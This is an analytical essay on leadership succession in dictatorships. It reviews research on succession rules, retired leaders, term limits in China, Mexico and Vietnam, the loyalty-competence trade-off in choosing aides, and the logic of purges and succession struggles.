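Svolik found that most changes of leader in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 did not follow constitutional procedure. *In the Shadows of Great Men*, a study of retired leaders, extends those data to 2019 and covers 472 changes of leader. In 181 of them, or 38 percent, the old leader left alive and by consent. Some of the others died in office. A dictator's death in office seldom ends the regime, which survived in 92 percent of 79 such cases between 1946 and 2014.

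Meng's *Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession in Dictatorial Regimes* (2017) examined successions in autocracies worldwide from 1946 to 2015 and found that having a ruling party did not strongly predict a peaceful succession. Meng also studied written rules in 47 African countries between 1960 and 2005. Regimes with a succession rule in the constitution and a leader who had picked a clear successor were significantly more likely to go through several successions, whether or not they had a long-standing party. At least in these countries, planning for succession seems to have calmed the elite more than it provoked heirs.

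Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, found that peaceful transitions were more likely in African autocracies whose constitutions made the vice president the successor. A vice president already has access to money and staff, so other factions are less likely to challenge him than to challenge a successor without a power base. Meng also found that autocracies with term limits were no more likely than others to have peaceful transitions, perhaps because a limit on its own forces one person out without giving anyone else a claim to the job.

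The resources that protect a vice president also make him dangerous to the leader. Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe dismissed his vice president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, in November 2017. The army took control within days, and Mnangagwa became president before the end of the month.

A succession rule might still benefit the ruler. Frantz and Stein (2017) found in *Countering Coups* that dictators with institutionalised succession rules were less likely to face coup attempts. They argue that officials with a good chance of rising later have more to gain by waiting than by plotting. An official who betrays a plot may also move up the line of succession, so plotters have more reason to distrust one another.

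It is hard to tell whether succession rules prevent coups, because a ruler who already feels safe may be more willing to accept one. Frantz and Stein tried to address this with instrumental variables, a method that uses only the differences in rules that arise from something with no direct effect on coups. Meng's findings raise a similar problem, because founding presidents and other leaders who start out strong are less likely to create succession rules. The rules therefore tend to appear where a weak leader has powerful colleagues, and those colleagues might have secured a peaceful handover without any rule.

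Cameroon may soon provide a test. In April 2026 its parliament brought back the vice presidency and made its holder the successor if the president dies, resigns or is permanently incapacitated. But the president appoints the vice president and can dismiss him, according to *Cameroon's New Vice Presidency* from African Law Matters. As written, this is the type of rule Meng found effective, but a vice president who depends so heavily on the president's favour may have little power of his own.

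All of this research measures whether a handover was peaceful, whether officers attempted a coup, or whether the regime lasted. None of it measures what the successor was like. Paul Biya, then prime minister, became president of Cameroon in 1982 because the constitution made him the successor when the president resigned. He was still president 43 years later, when parliament passed the amendment.

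A peaceful handover could improve the odds of a benign successor, because it removes the advantage that ruthless candidates have in a power struggle. But someone still chose the vice president or heir, and that person's preferences also affect what kind of leader takes over.

### Retired leaders as a check

Leaders who retire on schedule can help restrain their successors. They often keep friends in the party and the army, and can rally them if a successor tries to take too much power.

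*In the Shadows of Great Men* tests this with an unusual measure of power. For each ruler and year, it compares how many publications in Google's book database mention the ruler with how many mention his most prominent living colleague, leaving out anyone who has held the top post:

$$\text{power} = \ln\left(\frac{\text{publications that mention the ruler}}{\text{publications that mention the most prominent colleague}}\right)$$

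The study then measures how each ruler's score changes when his most powerful living predecessor dies. Most of these deaths were natural, so their timing should have little to do with the ruler's plans. Comparing each ruler with himself also removes the effects of fixed differences between countries and personalities.

A living predecessor of average strength reduced the ruler's power by about 0.17 standard deviations in the first year and about 0.25 over five years. The effect was strongest in party regimes and almost absent in personalist ones. Predecessors from a regime that had since fallen had no comparable effect, so the result is less likely to reflect the influence of famous old politicians in general.

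Predecessors restrained the current ruler mainly through appointments. When the predecessor was one standard deviation stronger, the share of cabinet ministers whom the current ruler had brought in was 6.6 percentage points lower. In Tanzania, many officers remained loyal to Julius Nyerere after he left the presidency in 1985, which made him a counterweight to his successor.

These effects are modest, and books in American libraries are an odd way to measure who holds power in a country like Laos, though the measure does correlate loosely with the personalism index. A rough calculation in the study also suggests that an average predecessor raises the yearly risk of a coup by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 5.2%. And the check lasts only while one elderly person remains alive and influential.

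Retired leaders may also choose badly, because they have policies, relatives and associates to protect. Several have tried to choose their successor's successor as well, which makes the current ruler less free to pick someone like himself but gives the choice to another autocrat.

### China's two-term practice

When Mao died in 1976, Hua Guofeng led the party because Mao had chosen him. Deng Xiaoping had pushed him aside by 1981 without ever taking the title of party leader. Hu Yaobang then held the post until Deng and other veterans forced him out in 1987, and Zhao Ziyang lost it in 1989. *From Power Balance to Dominant Faction in Xi Jinping's China* (Choi, Givens and MacDonald, 2021) cites the falls of Hua, Hu and Zhao as evidence that a Chinese leader cannot survive on a formal post without a network of followers.

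Deng's reforms in the same years included the 1982 constitution, which limited the state president to two consecutive terms, but the presidency is largely ceremonial. The party never set a written limit for its general secretary, who holds the real power. Stepping down as party leader after two terms became a practice, but a recent one. Jiang Zemin led the party for 13 years and chaired the Central Military Commission, which controls the army, for two more. Hu Jintao is the only leader who served ten years as head of the party and then gave up both the party and army posts on time.

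The practice also did not determine who would be next. In 1992 the older generation put Hu on the Standing Committee, intending him to follow Jiang. Hu took over ten years later, five years after Deng's death. Jiang's faction later backed Xi Jinping to succeed Hu.

*In the Shadows of Great Men* attributes Xi's quick consolidation of power mainly to the political weakness of his predecessor, Hu. When Hu took over in 2002, five of the nine members of the Standing Committee belonged to the faction of his own predecessor, Jiang, which limited what Hu could do. When Xi took over in 2012, only one of the seven members belonged to Hu's faction. Xi also took charge of the army at once, whereas Hu had had to wait.

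Choi and colleagues measured how far that consolidation had gone by 2018. They assigned officials to factions mainly by whether they had worked with Jiang, Hu or Xi. They then averaged each faction's share of the posts across four ranks: the Standing Committee, the rest of the Politburo, provincial party secretaries and governors. In 2007, after five years of Hu's rule, his faction averaged 24 percent and Jiang's 19 percent. In 2018 Xi's faction averaged 42 percent, and the followers of Hu and his ally Li Keqiang averaged 13 percent. In Xi's first six years, thirteen governors from his faction won promotion, compared with three for Jiang and two for Hu over the same span of their rule.

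Choi and colleagues call a faction dominant if it has close to twice as many posts as all its rivals together, a threshold they set themselves. In 2012 Hu's faction averaged 33 percent and Jiang's only 12, so Hu's would count as dominant if Jiang's were its only rival. They avoid this result by adding Xi's followers to Jiang's, which raises the rival total to 24 percent. The finding for 2018 is more secure, though less so for the Standing Committee, where Xi's faction had only three of the seven seats. Xi filled the committee with allies at the 2022 congress.

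By the time China abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, few people were able to defend it. The presidency was the only one of Xi's three main posts with a written limit, so removing it mattered mostly as a public sign that he meant to stay. Since 2002, Politburo members who had reached 68 by the time of a congress had normally retired, but Xi took a third term as party leader at the 2022 congress, when he was 69.

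Xi has not named an heir, and no successor had emerged when the Central Committee met in October 2026, a year before the next congress (À Punt, *Xi Jinping prepara el seu quart mandat sense successor*, 2026). On 24 November the authorities announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai, whom some observers had regarded as a possible successor (Yang, *Xi Jinping's Succession Conundrum*, 2026).

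Choi and colleagues suggest that by not naming a successor, Xi has denied his rivals an obvious person to gather around. That fits Zhou's model, in which a healthy ruler puts off the choice if the candidates are already powerful. But in that model, a ruler who waits too long risks chaos at his death. Xi will be 74 at the next congress, and a full fourth term would take him to 79.

### Where limits held for longer

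Mexico kept its term limit far longer than China did. From 1934 to 2000, eleven presidents from the Institutional Revolutionary Party and its forerunners each served one six-year term and left. Until near the end, each also picked his successor. Meng and colleagues credit this arrangement with ending violent conflict over the succession. An ambitious politician who was passed over could expect another vacancy within six years, and the outgoing president could hope that his chosen successor would leave him in peace.

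The limit survived partly because others defended it. President Miguel Alemán, who took office in 1946, considered a second term. Lázaro Cárdenas, a former president with a large following, rallied discontented party members behind another candidate. Alemán then backed down and offered a compromise successor. Like Xi, Alemán wanted to stay, but he faced a retired leader strong enough to organise resistance.

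Mexico's rule did much less to control what kind of person became president. In October 1968, under President Gustavo Díaz Ordaz, soldiers shot student protesters at Tlatelolco in Mexico City. Díaz Ordaz left office on schedule two years later, as the limit required, but his successor was Luis Echeverría, who had been his interior minister during the massacre and whom many Mexicans also held responsible for it.

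In Vietnam, more people have helped choose the leader. The Communist Party's charter limits its general secretary to two consecutive terms. The Central Committee elects him and has sometimes overruled the smaller Politburo. In 2001, it refused to keep Le Kha Phieu in the post although the Politburo had supported him. The party has also tended to divide the top offices of party and state among several people.

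Both practices have weakened. Nguyen Phu Trong combined the party leadership with the state presidency from 2018 to 2021, and the party then made an exception to its charter to give him a third term as leader. He died in office in 2024. To Lam, a former minister of public security, succeeded him and won a full term at the party congress in January 2026. Vietnam's leaders still have to win over a committee that can reject them. But the committee that could refuse Phieu a further term also granted Trong his third, so its power constrains leaders only when its members are willing to use it.

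### What a term limit does to the odds

Suppose each new ruler has a 20 percent chance of being malign, whatever the last one was like. If rulers serve 30 years each, a country has two in 60 years, and the chance that at least one is malign is 36 percent. If a term limit cuts each ruler's time to six years, the country has ten, and the chance rises to 89 percent. In both cases, malign rulers are in power 20 percent of the time on average, but the term limit makes the bad periods shorter and more frequent. That helps if harm builds up over a ruler's time in office and a successor can repair it, though it could make things worse if one ruler can do something irreversible within six years.

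How the next ruler is chosen also matters, because a president who picks his own successor may pick someone like himself. Suppose a malign president has a 60 percent chance of choosing a malign successor, and a benign president has a 10 percent chance. Malign presidents still rule 20 percent of the time in the long run, but once one takes over, the country can expect 15 years of malign rule before a benign president arrives. If every successor had a 20 percent chance of being malign, whoever came before him, the country could expect seven and a half years. Letting a larger group choose might therefore restore some of the benefit of a short term, provided that its members do not all owe their positions to the outgoing president.

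A poorly enforced term limit can be worse than no limit. Suppose that benign rulers obey a six-year limit and malign ones ignore it and stay for 30 years. Malign rulers are still only 20 percent of those who reach the top, but they now hold power about 56 percent of the time. The real gap would be smaller, because some benign rulers would also stay in office for fear of prison or exile, and some malign ones would leave. Still, a limit that depends on the ruler's consent removes only the rulers who are willing to go. Removing the others takes people like Cárdenas, who have enough power to make a president leave and a reason to use it.

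## Why do insecure rulers prefer loyal subordinates to able ones?

A president who means to stay in office has good reason to keep people like Cárdenas out of the government. Talented officials with followers of their own help a ruler run the country, but they could also help someone else take it from him. Weaker subordinates are safer, so the ruler faces a loyalty-competence trade-off. This trade-off also affects the succession, because regimes usually survive a dictator's death and the next leader is then likely to be someone the dictator appointed.

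### The ruler and the vizier

The best-known model of this choice comes from Egorov and Sonin's *Dictators and their Viziers* (2011). Viziers were the chief ministers of Ottoman sultans and other Muslim rulers, but here the word means any senior aide whose judgement the ruler relies on. The ruler in the model hires a mediocre vizier because that gives him the best chance of survival, not because he is vain or stupid.

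In a survey of the field, *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026), Egorov and Sonin give a simplified version. The ruler first chooses how able a vizier to appoint. The game then runs as follows:

1. A threat to the ruler appears, such as a plot or a mass protest. It is strong with probability *q*. Otherwise it is weak, and would fail whatever anyone did.
2. The vizier investigates. He always recognises a strong threat. He recognises a weak one with probability λ, which measures his ability, and otherwise mistakes it for a strong one.
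3. If the threat looks weak, he stays loyal, because there is nobody worth defecting to. If it looks strong, he weighs the challenger's offer, *b*, against the ruler's punishment for traitors, *c*.
4. If he stays loyal, he advises a costly defence, which always works. If he betrays the ruler, there is no defence, and the ruler falls if the threat really was strong.

Betrayal earns the vizier *b* if the threat is strong and costs him *c* if it is weak. Loyalty earns him a wage, which the model counts as zero. By Bayes' rule, betrayal pays if

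$$b > c\,(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

For a very able vizier, λ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to zero, so even a small offer will persuade him to betray the ruler. He rarely raises a false alarm, so when a threat looks strong to him, he can be nearly certain that the ruler would lose without his help. A dull vizier is wrong more often, so the same signs leave him less sure which side would win. This doubt, rather than his temperament, makes him more loyal.

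Harsher punishment is a limited deterrent because the ruler can punish a traitor only if he survives the betrayal. If λ is exactly 1, the right-hand side is zero however large *c* is, because the vizier knows that nobody will be left to punish him. A dictator has no court to enforce his contracts after he has gone, as a company does after its chief executive leaves.

Rewards work a little better. In a later version of the model, the ruler pays the vizier a wage greater than zero, and even a perfectly informed vizier stays loyal if the wage is higher than the challenger's offer. But the ruler doesn't know what the challenger is offering, and he can't promise to pay anyone after he has fallen.

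### The choice in numbers

Suppose the ruler gains 10 from staying in power and loses 1 by mounting a defence, and the punishment for treason is 100. The challenger's offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The ruler can hire an able vizier, who recognises 90 percent of weak threats, or a dull one, who recognises half.

| Chance that the threat is strong | Vizier | Offer needed to turn him | Ruler's chance of survival | Value to the ruler |
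|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Able | 10 | 55% | 5.4 |
| 50% | Dull | 50 | 75% | 7.1 |
| 10% | Able | 90 | 99% | 9.7 |
| 10% | Dull | 450 | 100% | 9.5 |

In the top row, the able vizier will betray the ruler for any offer above 10, and 90 percent of offers are that high. Half of all threats are strong, so the ruler falls 45 percent of the time. The ruler's 55 percent chance of survival is worth 5.5, minus a small expected cost for defences. The dull vizier wastes more money on false alarms but betrays the ruler less often, so the ruler is better off with him.

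When only one threat in ten is strong, the able vizier is less confident that the ruler will lose, so he betrays the ruler only for an offer above 90. The money he saves the ruler on needless defences outweighs the small extra risk. A weak ruler therefore picks the dull vizier and a strong ruler picks the able one, although both want the same thing.

If the ruler in this example could choose any level of ability, the results would differ even more. At even odds, his best choice would be a vizier who called every threat strong. That vizier could not tell weak threats from strong ones, but would never betray him and would be worth 9. At one in ten, the ruler would want a vizier who recognised about 89 percent of weak threats.

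These numbers are invented. The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), by one of the model's creators, calls it a toy model that can give a rough idea but not precise forecasts. Still, the model makes a testable prediction that rulers should value loyalty more when the danger comes from people their officials could defect to. Egorov and Sonin cite Mattingly (2022), who studied 12,000 appointments in the Chinese army. When the leadership's worries shifted from foreign threats to domestic ones, it appointed fewer officers with combat experience and more politically loyal ones. This fits the model well, since a Chinese general has little to gain from defecting to a foreign army.

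### Officials with nowhere else to go

In the vizier model, competence means skill at judging threats. An engineer who runs the railways well may be no better than anyone else at judging a plot, so the model gives a ruler no reason to avoid him. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) offers a reason.

In his model, a subordinate does a job such as running economic policy and also chooses how loyal to be. That loyalty determines the dictator's chance of survival. If the dictator falls, the subordinate loses his post, but a later dictator may hire him. Suppose a post is worth 100, and an able official has a 60 percent chance of working for the next dictator while a less able one has a 10 percent chance. If the dictator falls, the able official loses an average of 40 and the less able one loses 90, so the less able one has more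 reason to keep the dictator in power.

Zakharov found that dictators who care about economic performance hire abler people and lose power sooner. The dictators who last are therefore disproportionately those who hired mediocre people, which may be why long rule doesn't go with better economic results. He also found that patient dictators hire more incompetent people. The economist Mancur Olson had argued the reverse in the 1990s, saying that a ruler who expects to stay, like a bandit who settles down, gains from making the country prosperous. But a ruler with many years ahead also has more to lose if an able minister lets him be overthrown.

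Dessein and Garicano (2025), in *La Cordata*, study a milder form of disloyalty, in which talented people leave a struggling leader. Their examples come mostly from democracies. Bruno Le Maire left François Fillon's presidential campaign in 2017, after Fillon confirmed that he was under investigation, and became finance minister under the winner, Emmanuel Macron. In the paper's model, leaders who are far behind hire for merit, because they will probably lose anyway and may as well gamble on talent. Egorov and Sonin's weak ruler hires for loyalty instead, probably because a dictator may not survive defeat, whereas a defeated candidate can try again or find other work and so risks little by gambling.

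### How repression makes advice worse

Egorov and Sonin also used a version of the game that continues over time in their 2011 paper to study the succession problem of insecure dictators. In this version, a ruler who survives keeps his chance of ruling in the future, and what he loses by falling depends on how the next ruler treats him. They developed this into a theory of "degenerate autocracy", set out most recently in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026).

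In this model, the winner of each power struggle decides whether to execute the loser. A surviving loser can challenge the ruler again, and takes over if the ruler dies first. If the ruler has killed him, the next leader is a newcomer. Execution makes a challenge in the next period less likely, but it gives the ruler a permanent reputation for killing rivals.

Once a ruler is known to have executed a rival, he has nothing more to lose by killing, so he executes every later rival too. Anyone who overthrows him knows this. Even a new ruler who has never killed anyone will therefore execute him rather than risk his return, unless the old ruler seems likely to die soon anyway.

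The ruler then wants a duller vizier. In the example above, when one threat in ten was strong, the able vizier was worth 9.7 and the dull one 9.5. Suppose the outside threat is the same, but the ruler has now killed a rival and would lose 50 by falling, because his successor would execute him. The able vizier still fails him only once in a hundred times, but that now lowers his value by 0.5, to 9.2. The dull vizier never lets him fall and is still worth 9.5, so the ruler replaces the able one.

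A country can get stuck in this pattern, because a leader who expects the next one to kill him whatever he does gains nothing by showing mercy. A pattern in which leaders spare each other may also be stable, and is more likely when execution does little to reduce future challenges. Egorov and Sonin point to Mexico in the nineteenth century, where 17 of 54 leaders held the post more than once. More recently, Deng Xiaoping returned to power after Mao had purged him.

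They also find, less obviously, that once rulers are repressive, more effective repression leads them to appoint less able subordinates. If killing a rival gives a ruler more years without a challenge, each victory is worth more to him, so he takes fewer risks in choosing the people around him.

They conclude that a dictator might start with brilliant people around him and gradually replace them with loyal ones. He would then make mistakes even on matters that don't threaten his rule, because the people he chose for their loyalty advise him on those matters too.

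### Does this explain the invasion of Ukraine?

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 resembles the mistakes the theory describes. Vladimir Putin had been in power for over two decades and apparently relied on poor intelligence about Ukraine's strength and the readiness of his own forces. Egorov and Sonin report that he had increasingly turned from professional officials to old personal connections, and had given high government posts to as many as seven former bodyguards.

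The details fit less well. In the model, bad policy brings a ruler down when his vizier lies to help a challenger or misses a threat to the regime. Nobody seems to have tricked Putin into invading so that a rival could replace him. Egorov and Sonin accept this and attribute the decision to advisers who failed to warn him. That is plausible, but their formal results are about threats to the ruler's position, and the extension to a foreign war rests on informal argument.

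They also report that Putin ignored military and foreign-policy experts, in public and in private, unless they supported the war. In the model, the ruler always acts on his vizier's report, and he goes wrong because he has chosen a poor vizier. If Putin heard good advice and dismissed it, abler subordinates would not have helped. The model could still apply if he listened only to a smaller group that he had chosen for loyalty. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know who briefed him, what those people believed and what they dared to say.

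Other explanations don't require a decline in ability. A personalist ruler has fewer colleagues with the power to stop a bad decision. Repression can also leave him unable to tell whether he faces a real threat, because frightened people conceal their discontent. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) models this problem.

Egorov and Sonin's wider list of disasters is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose only cases that ended badly. It includes Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union, Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait and the Argentine junta's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. General Leopoldo Galtieri had been president of Argentina for less than four months when he ordered the Falklands invasion, so a long decline in the quality of his appointments can't explain it. The junta's earlier repression might have raised the stakes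 for him, though. A proper test would also include repressive rulers who avoided disaster and mild rulers who suffered one.

The theory's record also includes a failed forecast. In the 2023 version of *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin wrote that the war would very probably bring down the regime. In the March 2026 version, they dropped this forecast and wrote that the outcome is still unknown. A war can be a grave mistake without ending the regime that started it, but the longer Putin survives this one, the harder it is to call the invasion a mistake by the model's standard, the ruler's own interest.

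The invasion illustrates the theory well but is weak evidence for it. But the rise of old associates in Russia supports the claim that insecure rulers favour loyalty, and that claim matters more for the succession than the explanation of the war does.

### Rulers who can afford able aides

Some autocrats do employ very able people. Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, relied for most of his fifteen years in power on İsmet İnönü, a gifted diplomat and soldier who succeeded him as president. In Spain, Francisco Franco brought in technocrats whose reforms of 1957–59 laid the foundation for rapid growth. Egorov and Sonin note that Franco did this late in his rule, when their theory would predict loyalists, but that repression had already fallen drastically. If that also lowered the stakes for him, the case fits their model.

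In a newer theory, Scott Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja explain such differences by the ruler's own ability. The main threat in their theory is the aide, who can stage a coup and become the ruler, whereas Egorov and Sonin's vizier can betray the ruler to someone else for a reward. An aide who took power would then face the same choice about whom to appoint. The ruler can also appoint nobody.

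Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, describes three outcomes and names each after a historical figure:

- **Idi Amin.** The ruler of Uganda in the 1970s had no regular right-hand man and often served as his own defence minister. A ruler who is too incompetent to trust that he would win a contest for power may find that buying an aide's loyalty costs more than the aide is worth. Ruling alone also makes sense if power is so lucrative that any aide would want to take it.
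- **Molotov.** Most rulers who do have an aide choose one who is neither too able nor too incompetent. Stalin's right-hand man, Vyacheslav Molotov, was capable, but he was no match for Trotsky as a strategist or speaker.
- **Atatürk.** A very able ruler can take on a very able aide, because he is more likely to defeat him if it comes to a fight. Gehlbach thinks such partnerships are rare, since the right aide also has to be available.

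According to the abstract in the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026), able aides are dangerous because they are better at taking power and have more to gain from it, since they would be better at preventing coups afterwards.

The theory complicates Zakharov's point about officials with nowhere else to go. Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy*, note that an aide who resigns may face prison or death, so a coup may be his only way out. An aide with no alternatives will defend the ruler as long as he expects to keep his position. But if he thinks the ruler is about to turn on him, he has the same reason as Zhou's frightened crown prince to attack first.

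Rulers have other ways to make able people safer to appoint. Egorov and Sonin show that a ruler can appoint more able people to a council than to a single post, because a lone vizier can betray him without help, while council members have to guess what the others will do. They also cite a model by McMahon and Slantchev (2015) in which the ruler appoints the most competent general and keeps him short of money. Patronage ties may also make able officials safer to appoint in China, if growth really does help connected officials most. Dessein and Garicano add shared ideology to the list, since committed followers are less likely to leave when things go badly.

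A personalist ruler has reason to choose subordinates who depend on him. Lack of ability is only one source of dependence, so those subordinates may still be competent.

### The pool that a personalist ruler leaves behind

In an institutionalised autocracy, some senior officials owe their posts to a party committee, a former leader or an independent following. A personalist ruler instead chooses most of the people near the top himself, and he picks those who need him because they lack talent, lack allies or have no future under anyone else.

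Whether a ruler's preference for loyalty favours malign people depends on why his subordinates need him. None of these models includes malice. If malign and benign officials are equally likely to be mediocre, selecting for mediocrity doesn't change the odds of a malign successor.

Malicious acts may make an official dependent on the ruler. Egorov and Sonin treat the challenger's offer to the vizier as a measure of the vizier's affinity with the opposition, so the offer need not be money. An official who has tortured members of the opposition can expect a trial if they win, which gives him a strong reason to stay loyal even if he is very able and sees clearly that the ruler is in danger. A ruler who knows what such people have done can give them important jobs at less risk.

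Secrets can keep officials loyal in the same way. Hubert and Little study compromising material as a way to control subordinates. They point out that a leader who arrests or executes people loses talented agents and may deter others from joining the government. Blackmail lets him keep those agents, but it works only on people with something to hide.

Suppose that half of malign officials and a tenth of benign ones have done something that ties them to the ruler, and that he promotes 40 percent of officials with such ties and 10 percent of the rest. He then promotes 25 percent of malign officials and 13 percent of benign ones. If 5 percent of the original pool is malign, about 9 percent of the promoted officials are. These numbers are again invented, but they illustrate how a ruler who cares only about his own safety could fill his government with worse people.

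Which subordinates a ruler can trust also depends on his own character. Decent officials who serve a cruel ruler may want him to fall, and might help a challenger without any reward. He has good reason to avoid them, especially if they are able. A benign ruler has less to fear from decent people and more to fear from ambitious, unscrupulous ones. The same concern for loyalty could therefore lead a cruel ruler to choose mostly malign subordinates and a benign ruler to choose mostly benign ones. If so, personalist rule would tend to pass on the ruler's character, as in the earlier example of presidents who choose successors like themselves.

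However, many people depend on a ruler for innocent reasons, such as kinship, an old friendship or a humble background. Rulers also have reason to avoid the most ruthless candidates, who would betray them for a smaller advantage than others would. A filter for dependence may therefore remove some of the worst people, particularly those who are able and openly ambitious. An able aide can also be a restrained successor, as İnönü was when he gave up power after losing the 1950 election.

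Dependence and mediocrity are probably loosely linked. Dependence and malice seem to be linked mainly when the ruler is already cruel, because he then needs subordinates who will do cruel things and who depend on him staying in power. Mediocrity and malice have no clear connection. A mediocre successor may be worse at carrying out a malign plan, at least until capable machines can do it for him, but he can also do great harm by mistake. Egorov and Sonin think the preference for loyalty may have contributed to the famines under Stalin and Mao, alongside both rulers' disregard for human life.

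Subordinates whom a ruler chose because they lacked independent support are badly placed to inherit his power peacefully, whatever their character. Each owed his position to the ruler, and once he is dead, none has an obvious claim on the others' obedience. If there is no succession rule or heir, the contest to replace him may reward the ruthlessness he spent years trying to keep out of his circle.

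## Whom do purges and succession struggles leave standing?

Succession struggles and purges both thin out the elite, but they favour different people. A contender for a dead ruler's place needs allies, usually has to mislead some of them, and does better if he strikes first. An official who wants to survive a living ruler's purge has to avoid looking like a potential contender, which favours patience and obscurity and works against anyone with a following of his own. Someone who rises under a purging ruler and then wins the contest to replace him has been through both kinds of selection.

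### How contenders win

The Bolsheviks made Joseph Stalin general secretary of their party in April 1922, when the job seemed to be office work. His staff appointed officials to posts in the provinces. Those officials influenced who went to party congresses, and the congresses elected the Central Committee, which settled disputes among the leaders. Each appointment therefore gave Stalin a little more influence over who would settle his own disputes. In a note of January 1923, Lenin, who was dying, urged the party to replace Stalin with someone less rude, but Lenin's colleagues kept Stalin in the post. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev feared Leon Trotsky more and helped Stalin defeat him. Stalin then defeated them with Nikolai Bukharin's help, and by the end of 1929 he had defeated Bukharin too.

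This contest rewarded patience, attention to personnel and a talent for seeming less dangerous than one's rivals. It is harder to show that the most ruthless Bolshevik won. Trotsky had helped to crush the sailors' revolt at Kronstadt in 1921, and Zinoviev had run Petrograd during the Red Terror. Ruthlessness was so common among the contenders that it could hardly have decided the winner. Stalin had Zinoviev, Kamenev and Bukharin shot between 1936 and 1938, long after they had lost any power to stop him.

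In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022), the historian Joseph Torigian argues that the power struggles after Stalin and Mao depended more on personal prestige, compromising material about rivals, and control of the soldiers and the secret police than on who offered better policies or more jobs. He finds that the contenders differed less over policy than later accounts suggest, and that the rules about who could decide were vague enough for either side to exploit. He is disputing a common view that a body such as the Central Committee chose between the candidates much as an electorate would.

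When Stalin died in March 1953, Lavrenty Beria took charge of the security police. In June, Nikita Khrushchev and his allies had army officers arrest Beria at a meeting of the leadership, and the regime shot him in December. In 1957 most of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, voted to remove Khrushchev, who insisted that only the Central Committee could do that. The defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, had military aircraft bring the committee's members to Moscow, and told them how Vyacheslav Molotov and others had approved mass executions under Stalin. Khrushchev had approved arrests himself, but Zhukov supported him. Khrushchev kept his post and dismissed Zhukov four months later.

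In China, Hua Guofeng had a reputation for mildness when Mao died in September 1976. Within a month he and his allies had arrested Mao's widow and three of her associates, the Gang of Four. Deng Xiaoping later displaced Hua, who gave way without a fight. Torigian thinks Hua was never the rigid Maoist of later party histories, and that Deng displaced him mainly because Deng had far more standing among the veterans of the revolution.

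Torigian's account weakens the idea that these struggles simply picked the most ruthless candidate, because prestige is a different quality from ruthlessness. The arrests of 1953 and 1976 also suggest that striking first reveals less about a person than it seems to, since a benign contender who might die if he loses also has good reason to move early. A malign contender may still have an advantage, because he will strike out of ambition alone, whereas a benign one may wait until he is afraid.

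### Sparing or killing the losers

The winner must then decide what to do with the people he has beaten. In the theory of degenerate autocracy, killing a rival makes a ruler safer for a while but makes a later defeat more dangerous for him. Egorov and Sonin focus on that trade-off in *The Killing Game* (2015).

A simplified version shows what the choice depends on. Let *L* be what a ruler loses by losing office, and *D* the extra loss if his successor also kills him. Suppose a successor kills only rulers who have themselves killed. If the risk of overthrow is *r*<sub>spare</sub> after mercy and *r*<sub>kill</sub> after an execution, killing pays when

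$$r_{\text{kill}} \times (L + D) < r_{\text{spare}} \times L$$

Suppose *L* is 10, and killing the rival cuts the risk of overthrow from 40 percent to 20 percent. The ruler then gains by killing the rival as long as *D* is below 10. If the killing cuts the risk only to 30 percent, the ruler gains only if *D* is below about 3.3.

This calculation does not assume that the ruler is cruel. The rulers most likely to kill are those for whom losing power is nearly as bad as dying, and that might be true of a benign ruler with powerful enemies. But a benign ruler would also care about the rival's life, so we should expect him to kill in fewer situations than a malign one. Whether the winner spares his rivals is therefore some evidence of whether he is benign, and it is stronger evidence when the rivals were still dangerous.

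After defeating a plot against him in 1957, Khrushchev spared the losers. He sent Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador and put Georgy Malenkov in charge of a power station in Kazakhstan. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, they gave him a pension. Deng let Hua keep a seat on the Central Committee for two more decades. Sparing the losers changes who can compete next time, because experienced people stay alive, as Deng did under Mao.

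### When rulers purge

Officers are best able to resist a purge when the ruler is most afraid of them and so seems to have the most reason to attempt one. In Uganda in 1971, President Milton Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, and Amin overthrew him. In Pakistan in 1999, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed General Pervez Musharraf, and within hours the army had removed Sharif.

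Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, used a two-period game to work out when a purge is safe. The elite could overthrow the ruler now with probability *p*₁, or later with probability *p*₂. The ruler chooses how hard to purge, *c*, which reduces the later probability to *p*₂/(1 + *c*). The elite puts up with the purge as long as waiting still leaves it at least as strong as it is today:

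$$\frac{p_2}{1+c} \geq p_1$$

If officers have a 10 percent chance of staging a successful coup today and expect to have a 40 percent chance next year, the ruler can purge them until next year's chance is also 10 percent. If he purged any further, they would do better to strike at once. If they are stronger today than they expect to be next year, he can't safely purge at all. Rulers should therefore purge when their officers are temporarily weak.

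A successful coup gives the new ruler a chance to purge his allies. Everyone has just seen that he has enough armed supporters to take power, so few will join a plot against him until that information is out of date. Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in 1969 and then dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of them, Major el Atta, tried to overthrow him, but other officers refused to join, and the regime executed the plotters.

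Sudduth tested the argument on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003, using news reports to find every year in which a ruler dismissed, replaced or demoted military or security figures for political reasons. The count left out officers who had fought against the ruler during his coup. Purges occurred in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. For their first couple of years, rulers who had taken power in a coup faced a lower risk of another coup than other dictators did, and for about the first five they were more likely to purge. Other dictators purged least at the start, when their risk of a coup was highest.

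Sudduth also compared each year's estimated coup risk with the usual level in that country, and found more purges when the risk was lower. This support is not fully independent, because the statistical model used to estimate the risk already included how the ruler took power and how long he had ruled. Londregan and Poole (1990) also found that a successful coup raised the chance of another for up to six years, which is some evidence against the idea of a safe period.

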